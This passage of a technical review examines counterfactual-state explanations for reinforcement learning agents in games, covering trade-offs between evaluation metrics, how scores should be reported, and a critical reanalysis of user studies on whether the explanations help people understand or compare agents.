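### Which goals conflict?

Validity conflicts with keeping changes small because the agent changes its action only once the state has changed enough. The smallest sufficient edit leaves the agent almost undecided, so a slightly blurry redraw could return it to its original action. A larger edit is more likely to stay valid but includes unnecessary changes. The same conflict appears outside games. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a system that learns to alter tabular examples and receives a reward of 10 for a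 valid result, but at most 1 each for sparsity and proximity. Adding class information raised validity on every data set, by up to 8 percentage points, while sparsity or proximity got slightly worse on some of them. The paper suggests the uneven rewards as a possible reason.

This conflict forces a trade-off only when a method already makes good use of its changes to the game state. SAFE-RL did better than GANterfactual-RL in both respects, and the full version of SAFE-RL did better in both than the version without its two new losses.

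Keeping changes small also conflicts with making them visible. Olson and colleagues found that choosing the target action nearest to the query state often produced little or no change in the frame, so they preferred the action that required the largest move. They doubled λ for the flawed agent for a similar reason. Both decisions worsen proximity and sparsity, but they were sensible because a counterfactual can't explain anything to people who can't see what changed. The standard scores don't penalise invisible changes, so optimising them can produce adversarial examples.

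Plausibility can require larger changes too. Suppose Pacman would turn right if a ghost were five pixels further away. The nearest position at that distance might be inside a wall, and the nearest legal one might be twelve pixels away in the next corridor. A method that minimises distance would put the ghost in the wall. *CountARFactuals* (2024) studies this conflict for tabular data by plotting the plausibility a method can achieve at each level of proximity, which is more informative than reporting only the average plausibility and average proximity.

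Requiring plausible states can also mean returning counterfactuals for fewer queries, as RACCER did in its comparison with GANterfactual-RL. Averages over the returned states favor such a method, but it does worse on coverage.

### Sums, constraints and Pareto search

The simplest way to combine several goals is to add up the scores with weights, as Wachter and colleagues' formula and RACCER's cost do. Equal weights don't give the scores equal influence, however, because proximity hardly varies between frames and sparsity varies a lot. Suppose each frame gets 1 point if it is valid, plus its proximity and sparsity by Huber and colleagues' formulas:

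| Frame | Valid | Proximity | Sparsity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost removed, rest untouched | 1 | 0.9964 | 0.991 | 2.987 |
| Nothing changed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.000 |
| Ghost removed, rest off by one level | 1 | 0.9926 | 0 | 1.993 |

The unchanged frame scores better than a valid frame without the ghost only because the generator made background errors too small to see. Putting more weight on validity would reverse this ranking, but it would also make stock scenes score better.

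*CounterFlowNet* (2026) multiplies validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity so that a good score on one cannot make up for a complete failure on another. It also gives partial credit for validity when the model moves towards the desired answer, because a yes or no would not show whether the search was getting closer. With Huber and colleagues' sparsity, though, multiplying would give zero to the frame with a slightly noisy background as well as to the unchanged one. This is a fault in the sparsity measure, and counting only changes of more than, say, ten levels would give both versions of the ghost's removal the same sparsity. The tint would then contain no visible change, so requiring a minimum amount of visible change would exclude it.

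It is hard to know which weights suit people. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactual explanations of decisions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, then compared the ratings with seven automatic measures. Across all the explanations, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with people's ratings of overall quality, and it was weak (r = 0.307). The trust score compares how close an example lies to its new class and to the nearest other class. The other six measures, including sparsity and proximity, had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value.

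Within single data sets, some correlations were much stronger, but their direction differed between data sets. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. Their printed rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so unless they reversed it before the analysis, these preferences would be the opposite. Either way, no fixed set of weights would suit both data sets. Combining the measures didn't help much. The case they examine most closely is satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. There, the best model used three measures and explained a third of the variation in ratings, and adding more measures made the predictions worse.

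The study was large enough to detect only strong relationships, and it included only valid explanations, so it doesn't show that validity is unimportant. It also used tabular data rather than game frames. Still, it is evidence against treating a better average on the usual scores as proof of a better explanation.

A hard constraint suits yes-or-no requirements, such as validity in RACCER. *ACTER* (2024), which looks for action sequences that would have avoided an agent's failure, also treats validity as a constraint. To avoid tuning weights, it handles its other goals, including proximity and sparsity, with NSGA-II, a Pareto search that keeps the solutions no other solution dominates. Two of RACCER's variants also use NSGA-II.

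The method behind the R package *counterfactuals* (2023) treats validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility as four separate goals and returns a set of counterfactuals, so the user can decide afterwards how much each goal matters. The user still has to weigh the goals, and someone who asks why Pacman went left probably doesn't want to compare many game states.

Researchers compare such sets using the hypervolume, which is the volume between the set of best solutions and the worst performance found. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. *P²CE* (2026) reports an experiment in which a rival method had a larger hypervolume but tended to produce outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data. The hypervolume did not reflect this lack of plausibility because it was calculated only from two distance measures and the number of changes.

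The Space Invaders results have the same problem. SAFE-RL beats GANterfactual-RL on both validity and pixels changed, but neither SAFE-RL nor CSE beats the other on both. A Pareto search would keep CSE's repeated scenes among the best options, because neither measure shows that they ignore the query state.

For game states, the most sensible approach is probably to make validity and the rules of the game hard constraints, require at least one visible change, and then minimise the number of visible changes. This lowers coverage, but the reduction is easy to report.

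### What should a fair report of scores contain?

A fair report would make it possible to recognise an unchanged frame, an invisible tint and a stock scene from the numbers alone. It would include:

- **The share of all queries that received a valid and plausible answer.** Separate averages can hide how many states fail one test or the other. Validity should also appear for each target action, next to the level expected by chance.
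- **The direction and unit of every score.** "12% of pixels changed by more than ten levels" is much harder to misread than "sparsity 0.88".
- **Changes measured in valid states only, on queries that every method answered.** The small changes in CSE's invalid frames were no achievement, and a method that solves only easy queries will need smaller edits.
- **The spread as well as the average.** *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) recommends giving both L1 and L2 distances, coverage, and the number of explanations with one, two, three or more changed features. For a game, the natural equivalent is the number of objects that were added, removed or moved.
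- **A test for repeated scenes.** Take 100 query states, generate a counterfactual state for each with the same target action, and check how often each result is closer to its own query state than to the other 99. Stock scenes would match about 1% of the time.
- **Scores for simple baselines.** These should include the unchanged frame, one stored frame per action, and the nearest recorded state in which the agent chose the target action.
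- **The tuning each method received.** Researchers should give rival methods as many trials as their own, and state which score they used to pick the winner.
- **Frames chosen at random.** Samadi and colleagues discovered the repeated scenes by looking at the pictures, after the validity score had put CSE first.

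## Do counterfactual states help people understand or compare agents?

Counterfactual states have helped people with some tasks and not with others. Researchers have tested them, and a few close relatives, mainly on people with no training in machine learning:

| Task | With counterfactual explanations | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out the flawed Space Invaders agent | 90% right (CSE) | 57% after videos only | Clear |
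| Name the object that matters most to each of three Pacman agents | 1.65 of 3 points (GANterfactual-RL) | 0.80 without explanations | Clear |
| Find what made a coffee-making agent fail | 65% right (reverse world model) | 27% without explanations | Clear |
| Predict a gridworld agent's next action | 76% right (RACCER) | 71% with GANterfactual-RL | Small |
| Choose the gridworld agent that suits a goal | 53% right (RACCER) | 59% with GANterfactual-RL | None |
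| Choose the Pacman agent that suits a goal | About the same | About the same | None |
| Say how a car could have avoided a crash | 17% right (ACTER) | 18.5% with a simpler explanation | None |

In the three tasks with a clear gain, people mostly had to find the object that the agent couldn't see, that it was after, or that somebody had tampered with. A counterfactual state shows objects changing, so it comes close to showing the answer. Choosing an agent or preventing a crash takes reasoning beyond what the pictures show.

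### Which moments do people see?

A game lasts for thousands of frames and a participant can study perhaps twenty, so researchers have to choose which ones to show. Olson and colleagues chose frames by the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is low when the agent is sure of its action. They don't say outright whether they preferred high or low entropy, but two details suggest low. They cite earlier work on "critical states", where one action is clearly best, and they had to keep the chosen frames at least ten time steps apart, especially for the flawed agent, whose entropy was very low early in the game. An agent that is sure of its action usually needs a bigger change before it acts differently, and a bigger change is easier to see.

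The Pacman and gridworld studies used an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-Div instead. It scores each state by how much the choice of action matters:

importance(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The algorithm picks the states with the highest scores and skips those too similar to ones it already has.

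The two rules can select different states. Suppose Pacman reaches a junction with a ghost behind it, and the agent values left and right at 100 each and turning back at −50. The importance is 150, so HIGHLIGHTS-Div would pick this state. The entropy rule probably wouldn't, because the agent values left and right equally.

HIGHLIGHTS-Div tends to select moments close to large rewards and dangers, which can reveal part of the answer. If an agent earns points only for power pills, its most important states tend to have a power pill nearby. Huber and colleagues showed the same states to the group without explanations, so their comparison is still fair. In the gridworld, where shooting the dragon brings the only positive reward, the original algorithm returned mostly states in which the agent should shoot. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore modified it to include states with a wider range of Q-values.

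The scores come from the agent's own estimates, which is a more serious drawback for anyone looking for faults. An agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous will have similar estimates for fleeing and staying, so the algorithm may not select the moments when the agent is about to die.

None of these studies let participants pick the moment and target action, although CSE's intended users would. Olson and colleagues decided against this because people would need guidance to find the target actions that visibly change the frame.

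### Spotting the agent that can't see its cannon

Olson and colleagues had trouble finding a flaw that people couldn't detect by watching the agent play. An agent that saw only half the screen stayed in that half. One that couldn't see shots spent most of the game hiding under the barriers, and one that couldn't see the enemies never learned to play well. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. They settled on hiding the agent's own cannon. After 160 million training steps, this agent scored about as well as the normal one.

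The 60 participants, about half of them undergraduates, first played Space Invaders for five minutes and watched a video of each agent clearing the screen. They knew that one agent had a faulty sensor, and they had to say which agent it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, shots, cannon or barriers. They then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to, before answering the first two questions again. Half of the participants saw CSE frames as explanations, and the other half saw the nearest recorded states.

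| Group and time of answer | Wrong agent | Right agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE, after the videos | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| CSE, after the explanations | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours, after the videos | 9 | 19 | 2 |
| Nearest neighbours, after the explanations | 9 | 14 | 7 |

With CSE, the share who picked the right agent rose from 57 to 90%. With nearest neighbours, it fell from 63 to 47%.

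The paper reports conflicting statistics. One passage reports that nearest neighbours significantly improved identification (p = 0.0009), but another gives p = 0.1432 for the fall from 63% to 47%. For CSE, the paper gives p-values of both 0.0011 and 10⁻⁹. All these p-values come from Pearson's chi-square test, which assumes that the two sets of answers come from different people, but here the same people answered twice.

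A suitable test would count only the people who changed their answers. The paper doesn't report that number, but we can work out its range from the table. In the CSE group, between 10 and 13 people must have switched to the right agent and at most 3 away from it. The p-value is therefore between about 0.002 and 0.02, so the gain is statistically significant in every possible case. For nearest neighbours, the p-value is above 0.05 in every possible case, so the fall could be due to chance. The number of wrong answers stayed at nine, and the only visible shift was towards "can't tell". These data show only that the retrieved frames didn't help, which is weaker than Olson and colleagues' conclusion that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation".

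After the explanations, 60% of the CSE group named the exact flaw, compared with 17% of the nearest-neighbour group (five of 30 people). Random guesses at both the agent and the object would be right 12.5% of the time, and five or more people out of 30 would guess correctly in about a third of such experiments. But nobody in either group had named the cannon after the videos, when random guessing should have produced seven or eight correct answers among 60 people. The videos evidently led people to suspect other objects, so the nearest-neighbour group's rise from none to five may mean that a few people learned something.

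### What else could explain the gain?

CSE's weight λ was twice as high in the generator for the flawed agent as in the one for the normal agent. A higher λ changes more of the frame, which makes a cannon that stays put easier to notice. Some participants may therefore have picked the flawed agent because its frames looked different in general. One could test this by generating frames for a single normal agent at both settings and asking people which of the "two agents" is faulty. But the setting is unlikely to explain the whole result, because a general difference in the frames wouldn't lead 18 people to single out the cannon.

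The two groups also saw counterfactuals for target actions chosen by different rules. For CSE, the target was the action that required the largest move in the compressed space, and for nearest neighbours it was the other action with the closest recorded state. Olson and colleagues chose a rule to suit each method, since retrieving a neighbour for the furthest action would often have produced frames that looked nothing like the query state. This is a reasonable way to give both methods a fair chance, but because the
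 rule changed along with the method, the study can't show how much of the difference between the groups comes from generating frames instead of retrieving them.

The tutorial may also have helped. It taught participants that the highlights show where the AI "is looking for change to occur", and its practice example was a Space Invaders frame in which the cannon had moved under a barrier. Participants therefore knew what a frame looks like when the cannon matters. This lesson worked for the CSE group because the flawed agent's cannon never moved in their frames, but it could mislead the other group, who sometimes saw it move.

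Participants also did not rely on the counterfactual states alone. For each explanation, they said whether they had used the highlights or the altered frame. The most common answer in the CSE group was "mostly highlights", with 204 of 600 responses, while the nearest-neighbour group most often reported using both equally. Before the final question, everyone saw a chart of how often they had ticked each object for each agent, which several participants found especially helpful. One had suspected that the faulty agent couldn't see the barriers, but dropped the idea after seeing how often they had ticked barriers. The 90% result therefore comes from participants who studied ten pairs of frames per agent, for at least 30 seconds each, with the help of highlights and a tally.

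The result also comes from an easier task than the acceptance testing Olson and colleagues had in mind. A tester usually has only one agent, can't be sure anything is wrong with it, and has no list of four possible faults to choose from.

### Working out what a Pacman agent is after

Huber and colleagues objected that an agent which ignores an object is a special case, since people only need to notice that the object never changes. They instead used their three Pacman agents. One mainly hunted blue ghosts, one went for power pills and one avoided ordinary ghosts. Participants saw five states for each agent and chose, from a list of six objects, up to two that they thought mattered most to its strategy. They got a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one, and Pacman did not count as a wrong choice. Guessing one of the other five objects at random for each agent would earn an average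 of 0.6 points out of 3.

Of the 90 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 81 remained after exclusions. One group saw only the states and the agent's actions. The other two groups also had a slider under each state that gradually turned it into a counterfactual state from CSE or GANterfactual-RL.

| | No explanation | CSE | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 28 | 23 |
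| Mean score out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.001) and the CSE group (p = 0.038). A random person from the GANterfactual-RL group would outscore a random person from the group without explanations about 74% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

Some of this difference may come from the exclusions. Huber and colleagues dropped people who never looked at a counterfactual state, gave nonsensical answers or finished unusually quickly. Only the two groups with explanations could be excluded for the first reason, and the GANterfactual-RL group lost seven people while the group without explanations lost none. If those seven had stayed and scored 0.80 on average, the GANterfactual-RL mean would be 1.45. If they had all scored zero, it would still be 1.27, so the exclusions probably exaggerate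 the gain but don't explain all of it. The GANterfactual-RL group also started with the most positive attitude towards AI.

It is less clear what participants learned from, because many of the counterfactuals they saw may have been invalid. In the automatic tests on these three agents, only about half of GANterfactual-RL's frames and under a quarter of CSE's made the agent choose the target action. Huber and colleagues don't mention removing the failures from the study. If the same rates applied to the 15 states, about eight of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals and three or four of CSE's were valid, though all were labelled with an action the agent would supposedly take.

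Even so, the CSE group did better than the group without explanations. Huber and colleagues had expected the invalid frames to mislead people and make them do worse, and their one-sided test gave p = 0.953. A test in the other direction would have given about 0.05. Perhaps CSE's frames are informative even when they are invalid, because they reflect what the screen tends to look like when the agent takes the target action. Or perhaps moving a slider makes people look more carefully at each state. A placebo group that received frames with arbitrary changes could distinguish these possibilities, but none of these studies had one.

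Huber and colleagues also compare their result with two earlier studies that used similar tasks. Participants in those studies got 37% of the points with saliency maps and 60% with reward decomposition, which splits the agent's expected reward into its sources. Huber and colleagues put their own result at 50%, although 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. The ranking is only rough because the studies used different agents and participants. Unlike GANterfactual-RL, which works on an already trained agent, reward decomposition also requires an agent designed for it.

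### Predicting the next action

If people understand an agent, they should be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. Olson and colleagues avoided this test for Atari, citing a study in which people who had seen explanations sometimes predicted worse than random guessing, because agents can succeed in ways people find unintuitive. Prediction is more feasible in a 5-by-5 gridworld, where Gajcin and Dusparic used this test to compare RACCER with GANterfactual-RL.

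A user study compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL. Of the 153 people recruited through Prolific, 121 passed the attention checks, 63 with RACCER and 58 with GANterfactual-RL. Participants studied ten states for each of two agents. Each state came with two counterfactual states, one in which the agent would chop down an obstacle and one in which it would shoot. Participants then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations. The RACCER group was right 76.2% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.9% (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one prediction in 20.

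Both groups received explanations, so the study can't show whether either method is better than simply watching the agent. RACCER also had an advantage unrelated to how it chooses its counterfactual states. All its states are valid, compared with 58% of GANterfactual-RL's in the automatic tests. Gajcin and Dusparic filtered the examples for realism but don't mention filtering them for validity. If the 58% applied here, the RACCER group saw 30 correct examples of each agent's behaviour, while the other group saw about 22 correct ones and 8 false ones. This would probably have affected participants' predictions. Giving a third group 20 additional real states per agent, each labelled with the agent's action, would show whether counterfactuals offer anything beyond more examples.

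### Choosing an agent for a goal

Both studies also tested whether people could choose the right agent for a job. For each pair of Pacman agents, Huber and colleagues asked participants which one should play for them to score more points, and which one to survive longer. They left out one survival question because the two agents survived about equally long, leaving five choices. Participants could see their own earlier descriptions of the agents along with the same states and explanations. The three groups did about equally well.

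Huber and colleagues suggest that people need to understand the game as well as the agent. In Pacman, an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, which bring very high rewards, even if it survives for less time. People often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more. Their explanation seems right, but there is also a limit to what a counterfactual state can show. It may reveal what an agent pursues or avoids, but it gives little information about how well the agent succeeds.

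In the gridworld, both agents could complete the task, but one took longer routes to save costs and the other chopped through expensive walls to save time. Participants had to pick which agent was better for low cost and which was better for speed. They gave 67 correct answers out of 126 with RACCER and 68 out of 116 with GANterfactual-RL, where random guessing would give 63 and 58 on average. The difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.6509).

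This is a poor result for people who had just predicted the same agents' actions with more than 70% accuracy. One reason may be that they studied the agents one after the other. The agents differ most clearly when they face a wall, but both will chop down a tree, and many of their other actions are probably the same. Showing both agents in the same state, one where they act differently, would make them much easier to compare.

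### Explaining a failure

The largest gain comes from the coffee-making study by Singh and colleagues. Participants watched four videos of failures and got four snapshots from each. Of the 70 people, 37 also got a picture from the reverse world model with each snapshot, and 33 got only the snapshots. Everyone had to pick the right object and the right description of what had happened to it, and had a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right by guessing.

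| What the researchers did | Right with generated pictures | Right without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |

The task suited the explanation very well. One of the four snapshots always showed the moment when the agent went off course, and the picture beside it showed the world as the agent expected it to be, so finding the cause was mostly a matter of comparing the two. A real screenshot of the unaltered world might have worked just as well, and testing a group with real screenshots would have shown how much the generated pictures contributed.

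The last row tests knowledge of the agent most directly. Anyone who knows the recipe can work out that a missing ingredient will cause trouble. An object the recipe doesn't need should make no difference, and this one did only because the agent had trained in a single fixed world. More people found this cause with the pictures (ten of 37) than without them (one of 33), but most people who saw the pictures still missed it.

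*ACTER* gave the opposite result in a study of car crashes on a simulated highway. Its explanations show alternative actions, such as slowing down two steps before the crash. Sixty participants studied ten crashes with explanations. Half of the participants were told which earlier action to change and what to replace it with, and the other half were told only which action to change. Everyone then diagnosed nine new crashes without explanations.

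The first group identified the action to change in 42.6% of cases and the second in 42.2%, a difference of one answer out of 270. The first group found a way to prevent the crash in 17.0% of cases and the second in 18.5%, even though the second group had never seen a replacement action. The researchers suspect the task was too complex for non-experts, since it requires reasoning about a chain of events instead of a single state.

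Singh and colleagues gave participants an explanation of the same failure they had to diagnose, while ACTER's participants had to apply what they had learned to new crashes. The prediction test in the gridworld also used new states, and it showed only a small gain. So far, there is much better evidence that these explanations help people with the case being explained than that they teach people how an agent behaves in general.

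### Satisfaction, trust and false confidence

People's opinions of the explanations are a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. All 60 participants in the Space Invaders study said they found the explanations useful, including the 30 shown nearest neighbours, who became no better at picking the flawed agent.

The Pacman study found the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction averaged 3.77 without explanations and 3.20 with CSE. Huber and colleagues report only that GANterfactual-RL didn't raise satisfaction, but their results indicate that it lowered it. Their one-sided test for an increase gave p = 0.996, so a test for a decrease would have given about 0.004. The group that understood the agents best was therefore less satisfied than the group that received no explanations. Huber and colleagues suggest the extra mental effort and the visual flaws in the frames as possible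 reasons. Another may be that people who received no explanations didn't know what they could have been given.

In the gridworld, people rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete than GANterfactual-RL's, but the difference in how actionable they found them was not significant (p = 0.0729). The actionability result is disappointing because RACCER searches for states a player could reach.

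ACTER's participants likewise rated the full explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable than the simpler ones. They also reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent (p = 0.0342), but were no better at diagnosing crashes. The researchers call this worrying because people might rely on a system they don't really understand, and cite an earlier study outside reinforcement learning in which counterfactual explanations produced false confidence.

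Singh and colleagues found higher satisfaction, higher trust and a lower mental workload with the generated pictures, and count all three as successes. The higher trust is harder to interpret, because every agent in the study had failed to do its job properly and a person who trusted one more wasn't necessarily better informed. Trust is useful when it matches what an agent can do. The tests that came closest to measuring this were the choices between agents, and explanations made no difference there.

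Semifactual ("even if") explanations show a similar gap between ratings and understanding. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that they may improve people's understanding. However, Gajcin's later thesis reports that people rated them highly but that they had no significant effect on understanding compared with a baseline.

Newer work has added few tests with people. Gajcin and colleagues used only automatic measures in their 2026 bike-sharing experiment and left user studies to future work. Outside reinforcement learning, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation, feature importance scores, counterfactuals with single values, and counterfactuals with ranges of values. Only the ranges significantly improved understanding and trust over no explanation. This doesn't prove that ranges are better than single values, since two methods with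 similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

Counterfactual ranges would be easy to try in games. A single counterfactual state can show that Pacman would have turned right if the ghost had been five cells away. A range would cover every distance at which Pacman turns right, which is closer to what people need to predict its next move. Exhaustive search can already compute such ranges in small gridworlds.
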